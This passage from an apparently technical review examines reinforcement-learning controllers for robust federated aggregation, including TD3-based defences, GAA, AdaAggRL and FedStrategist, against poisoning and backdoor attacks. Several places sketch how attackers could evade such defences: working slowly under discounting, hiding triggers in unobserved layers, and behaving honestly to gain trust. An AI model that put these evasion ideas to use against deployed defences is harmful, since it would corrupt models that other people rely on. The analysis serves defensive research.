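The tighter norm therefore has the higher total, even though it does worse in each of the first 50 rounds. It remains the better choice as long as the later gain exceeds about 0.066 per round. A rule that minimised only the current loss would choose the looser norm.

The result depends on the discount factor. At 0.9, the later gain would have to exceed 19 per round to make up for the same early loss, which is impossible when even random guessing has a loss of only 2.3. At 0.99, the controller can account for effects over roughly the next hundred rounds, but damage 400 rounds away has a weight of 1.8%. A backdoor attacker who works very slowly could therefore do much of the early work while the controller still gives little weight to the eventual harm.

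### How TD3 learns the policy

Li and colleagues train their controller with TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient), which comes from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018). TD3 suits this task because the settings are continuous numbers.

TD3 uses two kinds of neural network, an *actor* and two *critics*. The actor is the policy, which takes a state and returns the three settings. Each critic takes a state and three settings and estimates $Q(s,a)$, the discounted total reward if the server uses those settings now and follows the actor afterwards. The critics start with different parameters and so make different errors.

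The critics can learn from individual rounds because the total from now on equals this round's reward plus the discounted total from the next round. For each stored experience $(s, a, r, s')$, TD3 computes a target

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\theta'_i}\big(s',\, \pi_{\phi'}(s') + \epsilon\big)$$

and adjusts both critics so that their estimates of $Q(s,a)$ move towards $y$. Here $\pi_{\phi'}(s')$ stands for the settings that the actor would choose in the next state, $\theta'_1$ and $\theta'_2$ are the critics' parameters, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\epsilon$ is a small random disturbance. The primes mark *target networks*, copies of the actor and critics that follow the originals slowly. Without them, every adjustment to a critic would immediately change the target it was supposed to approach.

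Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates counters overestimation. The actor is trained to choose settings with a high estimated value, so it tends to choose those that a critic has overrated. Suppose the loss would stay at 0.5 per round indefinitely, which gives a true discounted total of −50. One critic estimates −44 for the actor's next choice and the other estimates −53. Using the first critic alone would give a target of $-0.5 + 0.99 \times (-44) = -44.06$, about 6 too high, while using the lower estimate gives −52.97, about 3 too low.

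Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates to overestimates because the actor avoids settings with low ratings, so the error tends not to spread. An overrated setting attracts the actor, which then reinforces the mistake. They found overestimation in DDPG, the algorithm on which TD3 builds, by comparing its estimates with the rewards that followed in 1,000 test runs. The estimates were clearly too high on two simulated walking robots. For a server, the danger is a clipping norm that the critic rates highly but that lets the attack through.

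The actor learns from the first critic. Its parameters $\phi$ move in the direction

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q_{\theta_1}(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\phi(s)} \, \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(s)\right]$$

The first factor shows whether a slightly higher or lower value of each setting would raise the critic's estimate, and the second shows how to change the actor to produce that value. TD3 never has to differentiate the server's own calculations, which is useful because the trim rate acts in steps. With ten clients, a server that rounds down drops one value at each end at a trim rate of 0.19 and two at 0.20.

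The disturbance $\epsilon$ also helps with such steps. TD3 draws it from a normal distribution and limits its size. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a deterministic policy can settle on a narrow peak in the critic's estimates. The disturbance addresses this problem because a setting then has a high target only if the estimates for nearby settings are also high.

TD3 is called "delayed" because it updates the actor less often than the critics. It updates the actor and the target networks only after a fixed number of critic updates (*Application of Stochastic Control Algorithms for the Improvement of the Electron Injection*, 2024), so the critics' estimates can be corrected before they are used to update the actor. In DDPG, errors in the critic could spread to the policy and make learning unstable (*HypEMBER*, 2026).

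None of this removes the errors entirely, and planning far ahead makes them worse. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a critic's estimate contains the discounted sum of the errors at all later steps. A persistent error of 0.01 per round adds up to 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.9, but to 1.0 with 0.99. A high discount factor lets a controller accept an early loss for a later gain, but it also makes the controller's estimate of that gain less reliable.

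Fujimoto and colleagues report that TD3 beat the existing methods on seven simulated control tasks, but none of the tasks had an opponent. TD3's finished policy is deterministic, so it always returns the same output for the same state. The server sends the model to every sampled client, so an attacker with a copy of the controller could work out its output before sending an update. Fixed settings are just as predictable to an attacker who knows them.

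### What the reward counts

The formal reward, $-F(\hat w^t)$, depends only on the loss on clean data (inputs without a trigger). This is adequate against untargeted poisoning, which raises that loss. A backdoor can leave the loss almost unchanged, so a controller trained on this reward would gain almost nothing by responding. If removing the backdoor reduced accuracy somewhat, the controller could receive a higher reward for leaving it in place.

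The experiments evidently used a different reward. The appendix mentions a weight $\lambda$, with a default of 0.5, for "calculating the backdoor rewards", but gives no formula. The results also suggest that backdoors counted in the reward. Under DBA, the meta-RL controller had a backdoor accuracy of 0.28, compared with 0.80 for FLTrust, but its overall accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.70. That three-point gap would be hard to explain if the controller had learned from clean loss alone.

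The three-number action and the tests on mixed attacks suggest that Li and colleagues used a single policy, although they write elsewhere in the appendix that they trained the untargeted and backdoor defence policies "individually". Two policies could have had different rewards, one based on clean loss and the other with a backdoor term. But the server would then have needed a way to choose between them, and neither would have suited a mixed attack.

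The sentence may be left over from an earlier version. The project first appeared in 2023 as a workshop paper, *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (Pan and colleagues, 2023), and a longer technical report, which described separate policies for the two kinds of attack.

A natural way to combine the two aims in one reward would be

$$r^t = -\lambda F(\hat w^t) + (1-\lambda)\, B(\hat w^t)$$

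where $B$ is the model's loss on triggered inputs if the attacker's label counts as correct. A high $B$ means that the trigger does not work.

Someone has to choose $\lambda$ by judging how much accuracy to give up to block a backdoor, because training cannot settle that question. The choice changes which of the three fixed clipping norms that Li and colleagues tested under DBA is best. If the score is $\lambda$ times accuracy minus $(1-\lambda)$ times backdoor accuracy, the best norm is 0.05 for any $\lambda$ below 0.62, 0.1 between 0.62 and 0.73, and 0.2 above that. At a norm of 0.2, the backdoor works almost every time. A controller trained with $\lambda = 0.75$ might therefore learn to tolerate a backdoor because doing so earns a higher reward.

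A backdoor term based on loss also has no upper limit. Suppose a model has a clean loss of 0.9 and a $B$ of 4, which means it gives the attacker's label a probability of about 2%. Its reward at $\lambda = 0.5$ is 1.55. Another model gives that label almost no probability for any image, so its $B$ is 10. Its loss is also 10 on the tenth of clean images that belong to the attacker's class, which raises its clean loss to about 1.8. Its reward is 4.1, even though it can no longer recognise that class and the first model already resisted the trigger. A controller with only three settings may be unable to produce such a model, but a term based on backdoor accuracy would avoid the problem.

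The choice of reward also affects whether the convergence theorem of Li and colleagues applies. The theorem assumes that the attacker's gain is always proportional to the defender's loss. This is true of untargeted poisoning, where the attacker wants a high clean loss and the defender wants a low one. It is not true of a backdoor attack under the formal reward, because the attacker can gain without changing the defender's reward. Adding the backdoor term does not restore the assumption, because the defender still values clean accuracy, which a backdoor attacker has no need to reduce.

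Even a well-chosen backdoor term requires the server to guess the trigger and the target label. If the guess is wrong, the controller learns to suppress a backdoor that doesn't exist and is not penalised for missing the real one. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with their controller, meta-SG, against a backdoor attack that itself used reinforcement learning. When the server knew the trigger and the label and could train on the clients' real data, the controller removed the backdoor's effect and kept accuracy high.

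When the server knew the trigger but not the label, the controller was trained against attacks on all ten classes. Its protection was unstable because it sometimes defended the wrong label. When the server knew the label but not the trigger, the controller was trained with artificial triggers designed to be as effective as possible, and backdoor accuracy still reached nearly 50% by the end. The wrong reward may not be the only cause, since the controller had also been trained against the wrong attack and on artificial data. But in live training the server could not directly detect the failure, because its estimate of the reward would depend on the same wrong guess.

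## Why large action spaces are hard to learn and how they are reduced

An aggregation rule affects training only through the model it produces, so the most general action a controller could take is to choose the next model directly. For ResNet-18, which Li and colleagues train on CIFAR-10, the controller would have to choose about 11 million numbers per round, rather than values for the three settings they chose.

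Li and colleagues report no attempt to train such a controller, but simple calculations show why it would fail.

### Why the controller cannot write the model itself

A learner discovers good actions by trying random variations. Even if it only had to decide whether to raise or lower each model parameter by a fixed amount, it would have about $10^{3{,}300{,}000}$ possible actions. Large random changes to all parameters at once leave a model that guesses at random, so nearly all the rewards would be equally bad and the learner could not tell from them what to try next.

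Small changes keep the model working but reveal very little. Suppose the reward $R$ depends linearly on the $d$ numbers in the action $a$, with slopes $g$. The learner adds independent normal noise $z$ to all of them, scaled by a small factor $\sigma$, and estimates the slopes from the change in reward:

$$\hat g = \frac{R(a + \sigma z) - R(a)}{\sigma}\, z, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert \hat g - g \rVert^2 = (d+1)\lVert g \rVert^2$$

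The estimate is right on average, but the learner must average $d+1$ trials before the typical error is as small as the slopes. That means four trials for three settings, but about 11 million for 11 million parameters, or 22,000 training runs of 500 rounds each.

TD3 avoids this noise by differentiating the critic, but its updates then depend on the critic's accuracy. Suppose the true slopes have a combined length of 1 and the critic's slope for each number is wrong by about 0.01. This hardly matters with three settings, but with 11 million the errors form a vector of length about 33, and the actor moves almost entirely in the direction of the errors. For a step of length 1, the critic predicts a gain of about 33, while the true gain is about 0.03.

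Memory is the simplest obstacle. At four bytes per parameter, one copy of ResNet-18 takes 44 MB, and each stored experience needs at least two copies, the old model and the new one. A batch of 256 experiences, the size Li and colleagues used, would take 22.5 GB, but their graphics card had only 16 GB of memory. Even with only 100 units in its last hidden layer, the actor would also need 1.1 billion connections to its outputs, a hundred times the number of parameters in the model it protects.

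Ordinary training adjusts the same 11 million parameters without these difficulties because it calculates every slope exactly from labelled images. The server could do the same with the images it uses to compute the reward, but it would then just be training a model on those images. When Li and colleagues tried this for comparison on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.26 with the root data and 0.38 with artificial images, against 0.71 for federated training. The clients' updates contain information that the server's own images lack, and a controller that produced the next model from the current one alone would never use it.

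### Counting settings and schedules

Restricting the controller to a grid of settings makes the action space much smaller. Li and colleagues manually searched over seven clipping norms and five neuron clip ranges. Adding ten trim rates gives the controller $7 \times 5 \times 10 = 350$ combinations to choose from in each round. If the server samples ten clients, half of these are duplicates, because it can drop only zero to four values at each end.

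Over 500 rounds, 350 combinations per round make

$$350^{500} \approx 10^{1272}$$

possible schedules. Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, count multi-step plans in the same way. In one of their tests, an agent crosses a grid by moving right or down and must commit to 20 moves at once. Two options per move already make about a million plans.

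A policy chooses a combination of settings each round instead of fixing the whole sequence in advance. The critic's estimate for each combination includes the value of all later rounds, so the controller only has to find the best of 350 combinations for the current state. If there were only 1,000 possible states, a table of 350,000 values would be enough to describe the best policy, or 175 million if the best choice also depended on which of the 500 rounds it was. Real states are long lists of continuous numbers, so a neural network replaces the table and has to generalise between similar states.

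This shortcut works only if the state contains everything relevant to the future. If two histories lead to the same observed state but need different settings, the policy has to treat them alike.

The number of combinations per round still multiplies with every added setting. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues pre-trained their controller for 100 iterations, each with ten sampled attacks and at least one run of 500 rounds per attack. That is at least 500,000 simulated rounds, enough to try each of 350 combinations about 1,400 times. If two more settings with ten values each were added, the same number of rounds would be enough to try each combination only about 14 times. Adding four such settings instead of two would give 3.5 million combinations, and 500,000 rounds would cover at most one in seven. A network can infer the effect of an untried value from nearby values, but each added setting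 also gives it more interactions to learn.

Li and colleagues mention this exponential growth as an argument against manual tuning. The argument is weak for fixed settings but much stronger for schedules, which are too numerous to test one by one. Testing all 350 combinations of fixed settings takes 70 full training runs per attack, one for each pair of clipping norm and trim rate. By comparison, the controller's simulated rounds across all attacks add up to 500 runs of the length used for CIFAR-10.

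### What each reduction leaves out

The largest reduction comes from tuning existing defences instead of generating updates from scratch. In their 2023 technical report, Li and colleagues explain that a defence learned from scratch would have too many dimensions, so they combine several lightweight defences and learn only the settings. Of the three settings in the later version, only the clipping norm and the trim rate affect the shared model. For any given set of updates, the models the controller can reach therefore form a two-dimensional surface in a space of 11 million dimensions. Every point on that surface is the output of a known defence, so random exploration also does much less damage.

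The controller can respond only in ways that these defences allow. Suppose the eight honest clients send values between 0.8 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.0, and the two attackers always send 0.8. The average falls to 0.96, and trimming one value at each end lowers it further to 0.95. The attackers' values are within the honest range, so no trim rate or clipping norm can single them out. A server that kept a record of each client might notice the pattern over many rounds, but a controller with only shared settings cannot exclude a particular client.

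The number of defences has also shrunk. The technical report lists two groups of three settings:

- Against untargeted poisoning, the controller sets a trim rate, a clipping norm and a similarity threshold for FoolsGold, a defence that looks for updates with suspiciously similar directions.
- Against backdoors, it sets a clipping norm, the amount of random noise and either a neuron clip range or a pruning rate.

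The later version has neither the similarity threshold nor the noise, both of which have counterparts in FLAME. Li and colleagues do not test how leaving them out affects their controller's performance.

With continuous numbers instead of a grid, the controller can choose a clipping norm of 0.13 and draw on its experience with 0.1 when it does. But a continuous number cannot easily represent a choice between methods, so an engineer still has to decide beforehand whether the third number controls neuron clipping or pruning.

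Learning a separate policy for each class of attack reduces the search further. The two groups have three settings each but share the clipping norm, so there are five settings in total. With ten values per setting, searching all five together covers 100,000 combinations, while searching the groups separately covers 2,000. This works if the server faces one class of attack at a time. In a mixed attack, the policy for untargeted poisoning may set the clipping norm to 1 while the backdoor policy sets it to 0.1, and the server can apply only one. Separate searches also miss interactions, such as the one in the FLAME experiments, where filtering and clipping reduced the noise the server needed by a factor of ten.

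The state is also smaller, since the policy receives only the model's last two hidden layers. The size of the reduction depends on what counts as a layer. If Li and colleagues mean the last two convolutional layers of ResNet-18, which hold about 4.7 million parameters, the state is still more than 40% of the model.

An attacker could place a backdoor in the layers that the controller does not observe. The early layers of an image classifier detect small local patterns, and many triggers are patterns of this kind. Suppose an attacker alters only these layers, so that a patch of pixels produces the same internal signal as a picture of a truck. The last two layers need no change, since they already turn that signal into the label "truck". The controller would receive the same state with and without the backdoor, so it would have to choose the same settings. Later rounds of honest training might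 leave some trace of the backdoor in the last layers, but this is not guaranteed. Li and colleagues do not compare controllers that observe different numbers of layers.

The final reduction is to the simulated attackers' action space. In its most general form, an attacker's action is a complete update for every malicious client in the round. With two such clients and ResNet-18, that is 22 million numbers. Li and colleagues use learned attacks whose actions have only three numbers, and all clients under the same attacker take the same action. In the technical report, the attacker also observes how many of its clients the server has sampled in the current round, information the defending controller never receives.

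Real attackers can divide the work, but a controller trained against identical attackers never encounters such tactics. For example, one client might send a very long update to raise the controller's maximum clipping norm while another sends a harmful update of moderate length. Some clients might also behave honestly for a hundred rounds to gain trust while others attack.

Li and colleagues tested an attacker with less freedom than the one used in training. On MNIST, their controller meta-SG reached an accuracy of 0.865 against the training attacker, which chooses three numbers, and 0.872 against a version that chooses only one, so the two extra numbers made the attack slightly stronger. The comparison does not include attackers with more freedom than the training attacker, which are the greater danger.

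### How the action grows with the number of clients

Instead of choosing shared settings, a controller could give each client its own weight in the average, choose one of several aggregation rules, or select the clients whose updates the server will use. The table shows the size of the action in each design, assuming five aggregation rules.

| Design | Growth | 10 clients in a round | 100 clients in a round |
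|---|---|---|---|
| Shared settings | Constant | 3 numbers | 3 numbers |
| One weight per client | Linear in clients | 10 numbers | 100 numbers |
| Choice among rules | Number of rules | 5 options | 5 options |
| Subset of clients | Exponential in clients | 1,024 options | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ options |

The larger designs can be more precise. In the running example with two attackers at −9, the best trim rate gives 0.95. With individual weights, the server could get exactly 1.0 by giving both attackers a weight of zero and each honest client one eighth. Selecting only the honest clients would give the same result.

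With one weight per client, the number of outputs grows linearly with the number of clients, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. If each weight could take ten values, ten clients would give $10^{10}$ combinations. The server also samples different clients in every round, so the fourth output may refer to one phone in one round and a different phone in the next. A network can handle this by applying the same scoring function to each client's update, so that the number of parameters to learn does not depend on the number of clients.

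Choosing among rules keeps the action space small, but the controller must also choose each rule's settings. A list with the trimmed mean at five trim rates and Krum with three assumed numbers of attackers has eight options instead of two.

### General methods for large action spaces

Reinforcement learning researchers have developed several ways to handle large actions. Tavakoli, Pardo and Kormushev (2017), in *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a network that rates each dimension of the action separately. A shared part processes the state, and then one branch per dimension rates the options for that dimension. In branch $i$, the value of option $a_i$ is

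$$Q_i(s, a_i) = V(s) + A_i(s, a_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'_i} A_i(s, a'_i)$$

where $V(s)$ is a value for the state that all branches share, $A_i$ is the advantage of one option over the others and $n$ is the number of options in the branch. The controller takes the best option from each branch. For the grid of defence settings, this means $7 + 5 + 10 = 22$ outputs instead of 350. In the largest test, a simulated humanoid with 17 joints and 33 options per joint, Tavakoli and colleagues needed 561 outputs for $6.5 \times 10^{25}$ possible actions.

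The drawback is that the branches choose independently. Suppose a tight clipping norm works well with a low trim rate and a loose norm works well with a high one, but the other two pairings work badly. If the controller tries all four pairings equally often, each branch's two options do equally well on average, and the branches may settle on a bad pair. One branch may settle on an option by chance, and the other can then learn to match it. The shared part of the network helps the branches coordinate. When Tavakoli and colleagues replaced it with a separate network for each joint, performance fell quickly as the number of joints increased.

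Choosing the settings one after another would represent these interactions directly. The controller would pick a clipping norm first and then a trim rate to suit it. Metz and co-authors developed a method of this kind. Tavakoli and colleagues object that it needs a fixed order and becomes less accurate with each added dimension, but neither problem seems serious for three settings that already have a natural order.

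A defence with three settings may not need branching. Tavakoli and colleagues tested a simulated arm with three joints and five or nine options per joint, which gives 125 or 729 combinations. An ordinary network that rated every combination learned about as fast as the branching one. With five joints and nine options per joint, the ordinary network had 59,049 combinations to rate, which required too much computation to run. The limit also depends on the task. On a simulated hopping robot, the ordinary network failed with only 4,913 combinations. A grid of 350 combinations is probably manageable, although none of these robots faced an opponent, unlike a defence under attack.

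*An Advantage-based Optimization Method for Reinforcement Learning in Large Action Space* (2024) builds on the same structure. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (2026) applies it to traffic lights, with 49 options in each local branch and 41 in a global one. Two local branches and the global one would give 98,441 combinations but need only 139 outputs.

Another approach places discrete actions in a continuous space. In the method of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the actor outputs a point in that space, the controller finds the $k$ valid actions closest to it, and the critic picks the best one. They tested the method with up to a million actions.

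The choice of $k$ matters less than one might expect. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each nearby action has a probability $p$ of being bad, with a value $c$ below that of the actor's point. The values of the others are spread evenly up to $b$ above or below it. The best of $k$ candidates then falls short of the highest possible value by an average of

$$p^k (c - b) + \frac{2b}{k+1} \cdot \frac{1 - p^{k+1}}{1 - p}$$

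With $p = 0.1$, $b = 1$ and $c = 2$, the shortfall is 1.2 for one candidate, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten.

This approach suits client selection. With ten clients in a round, the critic can rate all 1,024 subsets. With 100 clients, there are too many subsets to list, but the actor can output a number between 0 and 1 for each client, and rounding these numbers gives a starting subset. The critic can then compare the 100 neighbours formed by adding or removing one client. *Dynamic Neighborhood Construction for Structured Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2023) describes a search of this kind, which starts from one discrete action and examines its neighbours.

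Aggregation rules have no natural positions in a continuous space. Krum, for example, is not "between" the median and the trimmed mean. A controller could learn to assign the rules positions based on their effects. *Breaking the Grid* (2026) describes a method by Chandak and co-authors that trains a model to predict which action led from one state to the next, so that actions with similar effects end up close together. It learns from as many as 600,000 randomly chosen steps, equivalent to 1,200 federated training runs of 500 rounds. That much training would not be worthwhile for five rules, but it might be for thousands of combinations of rules and settings.

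The federated controller of Li and colleagues already uses a simple form of the continuous approach. Its actor outputs the trim rate as a continuous number, which the server rounds to a whole number of values to trim. The server applies this result without using the critic to compare neighbouring options. With ten clients there are at most five options, so the critic could rate all of them in every round with very little extra computation.

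## Learning to weight clients or choose among aggregation rules

Li and colleagues' controllers apply the same settings to every client in a round. A controller can also give each client its own weight in the average, or change the aggregation rule from one round to the next. Both approaches require evidence about which updates to trust, and the systems below differ mainly in where that evidence comes from.

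### Weights from a few examples on the server

*Justinian's GAAvernor* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early agent of this kind, called GAA, which was meant to work even when half or more of the clients are malicious. Krum and the median cannot do this because they rely on agreement among the updates, and a malicious majority can submit updates that agree with each other.

In each round GAA observes the updates, the shared model, its own previous weights and the model's loss on a small dataset that the server holds. This is a form of root data, although it may come from a slightly different source than the clients' data. GAA's action is a list of weights $\alpha_i$, one per client, which are never negative and add up to 1:

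$$w^{t+1} = w^t - \eta \sum_i \alpha_i^t\, g_i^t$$

Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single attacker can control any weighted sum with fixed weights. This result does not apply to GAA because it changes the weights during training.

The reward is the fall in loss on the server's dataset. Li and colleagues reward a low loss, while GAA rewards a falling one, but the two are closely related. If $L_t$ is the loss at step $t$ of a run of $T$ rounds, the discounted total is

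$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t (L_t - L_{t+1}) = L_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}L_t - \gamma^{T-1}L_T$$

The agent cannot change $L_0$, so it has to keep the later losses low. Pan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 and episodes of five rounds. These settings put 66% of the weight on the loss after the fifth round and none on later losses. GAA's planning horizon is therefore five rounds, compared with roughly a hundred for the controller of Li and colleagues.

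The policy is a simple recurrent network whose previous output is part of its next input. It needs no critic, because the server knows exactly how the weights produce the next model and can calculate how the loss responds to each weight. A small increase in client $i$'s weight lowers the next loss at the rate $\eta\, \nabla L(w^{t+1}) \cdot g_i^t$. This rate is positive when the client's update points in a similar direction to one computed from the server's own examples, so GAA's immediate learning signal is close to the comparison that FLTrust makes by formula.

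Pan and colleagues tested GAA on MNIST, CIFAR-10, restaurant reviews from Yelp and US healthcare records, with ten clients for Yelp and 50 for the other tasks. For Yelp and healthcare, the server used fewer than ten examples, taken from a region that supplied none of the clients' data. When 20% of clients were malicious, every defence that finished its run worked. When 50% were malicious, the other defences did no better than guessing on Yelp, while GAA reached over 80% accuracy, compared with 84.5% without an attack. GAA did about as well when 70% were malicious.

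GAA's weights also identify attackers. On MNIST with 35 malicious clients out of 50, the 35 clients with the lowest weights were attackers 99.9% of the time. A rival method that flags the updates furthest from the rest was right about only 57.1% of the clients it flagged, or 20 out of 35. One would expect this result if it flagged all 15 honest clients and filled the remaining 20 places with attackers.

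The attack in these tests was a crude one in which malicious clients sent a value very close to 0.5 for every parameter. For ResNet-18, this makes an update with a length of about 1,670. Clipping would have limited the damage, but none of the defences compared clipped updates.

The attackers followed scripts rather than learning, but Pan and colleagues designed some of the scripts to exploit GAA's learning. In one, 70% of the clients behaved honestly for 1,000 rounds and then attacked. In another, each compromised client had a 50% chance of switching between honest and malicious behaviour every five rounds. GAA reached about 90% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 96.4% without an attack. In a third script, the attackers used examples similar to the server's own and sent updates that lowered the loss on those examples but raised it on the training data. Accuracy was close to normal on Yelp,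 at about 82%, but on the healthcare task it was about 65%, compared with 73.1% without an attack. Pan and colleagues concede that an attacker with the server's exact examples could gain GAA's full trust.

GAA's convergence proof for attackers whose number changes unpredictably assumes a convex loss and at least one client that is always honest. In the proof, GAA converges by putting all its weight on that client, which amounts to training on one machine. This would do little harm in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, because every client had a copy of the whole training set. In real federated learning, the server would lose the information in the other clients' data.

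GAA is also designed for the same clients taking part in every round, so its previous weights are of little use if the server samples different clients each time. Pan and colleagues add that GAA may fail against attacks that target particular inputs, because a backdoor barely changes the loss used to compute the reward.

Two algorithms from Regatti, Chen and Gupta (2020), ByGARS and ByGARS++, resist a malicious majority without reinforcement learning. They use data on the server to compute a reputation score for each client, then use the scores as weights. ByGARS++ needs only one extra inner product per client per round. It has a convergence proof for strongly convex losses with any number of attackers, as long as they distort their updates by multiplying them with noise. The resistance of these algorithms, like that of GAA, seems to depend mainly on the server's data.

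### Weights from reconstructed data

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, judge a client's honesty by whether its updates all fit one stable dataset. An honest client's updates should, because it trains on the same data whenever the server selects it. A malicious client designs its updates to do damage, so the data that would explain them may change from round to round.

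Their system, AdaAggRL, tests this by *gradient inversion*. For each update, the server starts with 16 blank images and adjusts them over 30 steps so that training on them would produce an update in nearly the same direction. A pre-trained network converts the images into lists of features. The server then measures how far apart two sets of features are with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy and turns this distance $d$ into a similarity:

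$$S = 2\cos\left(\tanh\frac{d}{2}\right) - 1$$

Identical sets have a similarity of 1. A distance of 1 gives 0.79, and very large distances give about 0.08.

AdaAggRL observes four similarities for each client:

- between the client's update and the update that the reconstructed images would produce, which indicates how reliable the reconstruction is
- between the client's current and earlier data
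- between the client's current data and the average over all clients in the round
- between the client's earlier data and that average

Its action consists of four weights, which add up to 1 and set how much each similarity counts, and a threshold $b$. The server calculates a score for each client and excludes those whose score is at most $b$ times the highest. If the weights are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, an honest client with similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 scores 0.85, and an attacker with 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.44. If 0.85 is the highest score and $b$ is 0.6, the cut-off is 0.51 and the server excludes the attacker. (The published method also rescales the scores first.) The server weights the remaining clients in proportion to their scores.

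The server also counts each client's exclusions, subtracts one for every round the client passes, and reduces the weight of clients with a high count. An attacker who behaves well for one round therefore does not immediately regain full influence.

This design can give every client a different weight, but the action is always five numbers, however many clients take part. The reward is again the fall in loss. Wang and colleagues train the policy with TD3, the algorithm that Li and colleagues use, and set the discount factor to 0.99. With this discount factor, the formula above makes their objective nearly the same as rewarding a low loss over a long run.

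The AdaAggRL experiments used MNIST, two similar datasets and CIFAR-10. Of the 100 clients, 20 were malicious, and ten were sampled per round. The attacks were IPM, LMP, "explicit boosting" (in which attackers magnify a harmful update) and an untargeted attack that itself uses reinforcement learning. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 500 rounds.

| Defence | Explicit boosting | IPM | LMP | Learned attack |
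|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 0.100 | 0.659 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Median | 0.448 | 0.731 | 0.102 | 0.090 |
| Clipping, then median | 0.709 | 0.736 | 0.605 | 0.115 |
| Krum | 0.724 | 0.703 | 0.728 | 0.090 |
| FLTrust | 0.579 | 0.671 | 0.731 | 0.645 |
| AdaAggRL | 0.745 | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.753 |

Against the three scripted attacks, AdaAggRL was one to three points ahead of the best alternative, but a different alternative was best each time. Against the learned attack, it was 11 points ahead of FLTrust, and the other defences fell to roughly chance level. The gap was larger on MNIST with uneven data ($q = 0.5$), where AdaAggRL scored 0.956 and the next best defence scored 0.49.

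The figures for the learned attack warrant some caution because Wang and colleagues seem to have measured the other defences on as few as 32 or 200 test images. Across all the datasets, 24 of the 25 results for those defences under this attack are multiples of 0.005 or of 1/32, unlike the rest of the results. With 32 images, an accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of about nine points, though most of the gaps are too wide for this to matter.

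The learned attacker adapted to AdaAggRL only once. Wang and colleagues first trained the attacker against the other defences, then trained a temporary version of AdaAggRL against it. They improved the attack against this temporary version, and finally trained and tested the defence against the improved attack. The attacker therefore never trained against the finished defence. Letting it do so would be a harder test, and is the situation a server would face after deployment.

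An attacker might also avoid detection by being consistent. A client that always trains on the same mislabelled images has stable data, and the images look ordinary. AdaAggRL compares image features, not labels, so all four similarities could be high. Backdoor clients also use the same doctored images each time, and 16 rough reconstructions are unlikely to show a small trigger. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unclear whether AdaAggRL would stop a backdoor. In their conclusion, they propose an attack that keeps the reconstructed data stable on purpose, but they did not test it.

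Reconstruction takes time. A CIFAR-10 round took 7.2 seconds, compared with 3.5 to 4.5 seconds for most other defences and 8.7 for Krum. Reconstruction also raises a privacy question, since clients join federated learning to avoid showing the server their data.

### Choosing a rule for each round

A controller that chooses among aggregation rules has only a few options, so it can use a *bandit* algorithm. A bandit tries one option at a time, receives only that option's reward, and must divide its trials between options that have done well and options it has rarely tried. It learns much faster than TD3 because it does not model how a choice affects later rounds.

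Hu and co-authors built a bandit called SARA that favours the aggregation rule with the best record so far. Haque, Kamal and Hossain (2025), in *FedStrategist*, object that a rule's average record is a poor guide to how it will do in the current round. Their bandit first measures the variance of the updates' lengths, the average cosine similarity between pairs of updates, and the length of the mean update. It then chooses plain averaging, the median or Krum.

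The algorithm, LinUCB, calculates a score for each rule $a$ from these observations $x$ and picks the highest:

$$x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$$

The first term is the predicted reward, a linear function whose coefficients $\hat\theta_a$ come from past rounds. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix $A_a$ grows each time the server uses the rule, so the bonus is large for rules the server has seldom tried under similar conditions. Haque and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.5.

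The reward is the gain in accuracy on a small validation set minus $\lambda$ times a penalty, which is 0.1 for averaging, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum. They tested the system on CIFAR-10 with a small network and 20 clients, five of them malicious. Malicious clients send oversized updates in the "standard" attack and updates that match the average length of honest updates in the "stealth" attack. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

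| Clients' data | Attack | Averaging | Median | Krum | FedStrategist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | Standard | 20.17 | 27.38 | 10.00 | 28.73 |
| Moderately different | Stealth | 39.43 | 33.25 | 21.41 | 38.82 |
| Similar | Standard | 43.29 | 44.39 | 39.97 | 44.31 |

FedStrategist came first in only one of the three cases, by 1.35 points. But it was never more than 0.61 points behind the best rule, whereas averaging was 7.2 points behind in the first case and the median was 6.2 points behind in the second. This is a reasonable argument for switching between rules when the conditions aren't known in advance.

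Haque and colleagues claim more than these figures support. They call Krum the clear winner when the clients' data are similar, but it finished last there. They also say that raising $\lambda$ makes the server more cautious, but it makes the server *less* likely to choose a robust rule. The robust rules carry a larger penalty, which $\lambda$ scales, so the median has to gain $0.3\lambda$ more accuracy than averaging to be worth choosing. In the stealth test, the bandit chose averaging in 92% of rounds at the lowest $\lambda$ and in 94% at each of the three higher values.

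Haque and colleagues explain averaging's win under the stealth attack by arguing that the attack secretly compromised the averaged model, but they report no backdoor accuracy or any other measure of hidden damage. A simpler explanation is that there may have been nothing to defend against. Haque and colleagues describe the standard attacker as multiplying its honest update by about five, without reversing it. If the stealth attacker also keeps the honest direction but sends an update of normal length, it behaves almost like an honest client.

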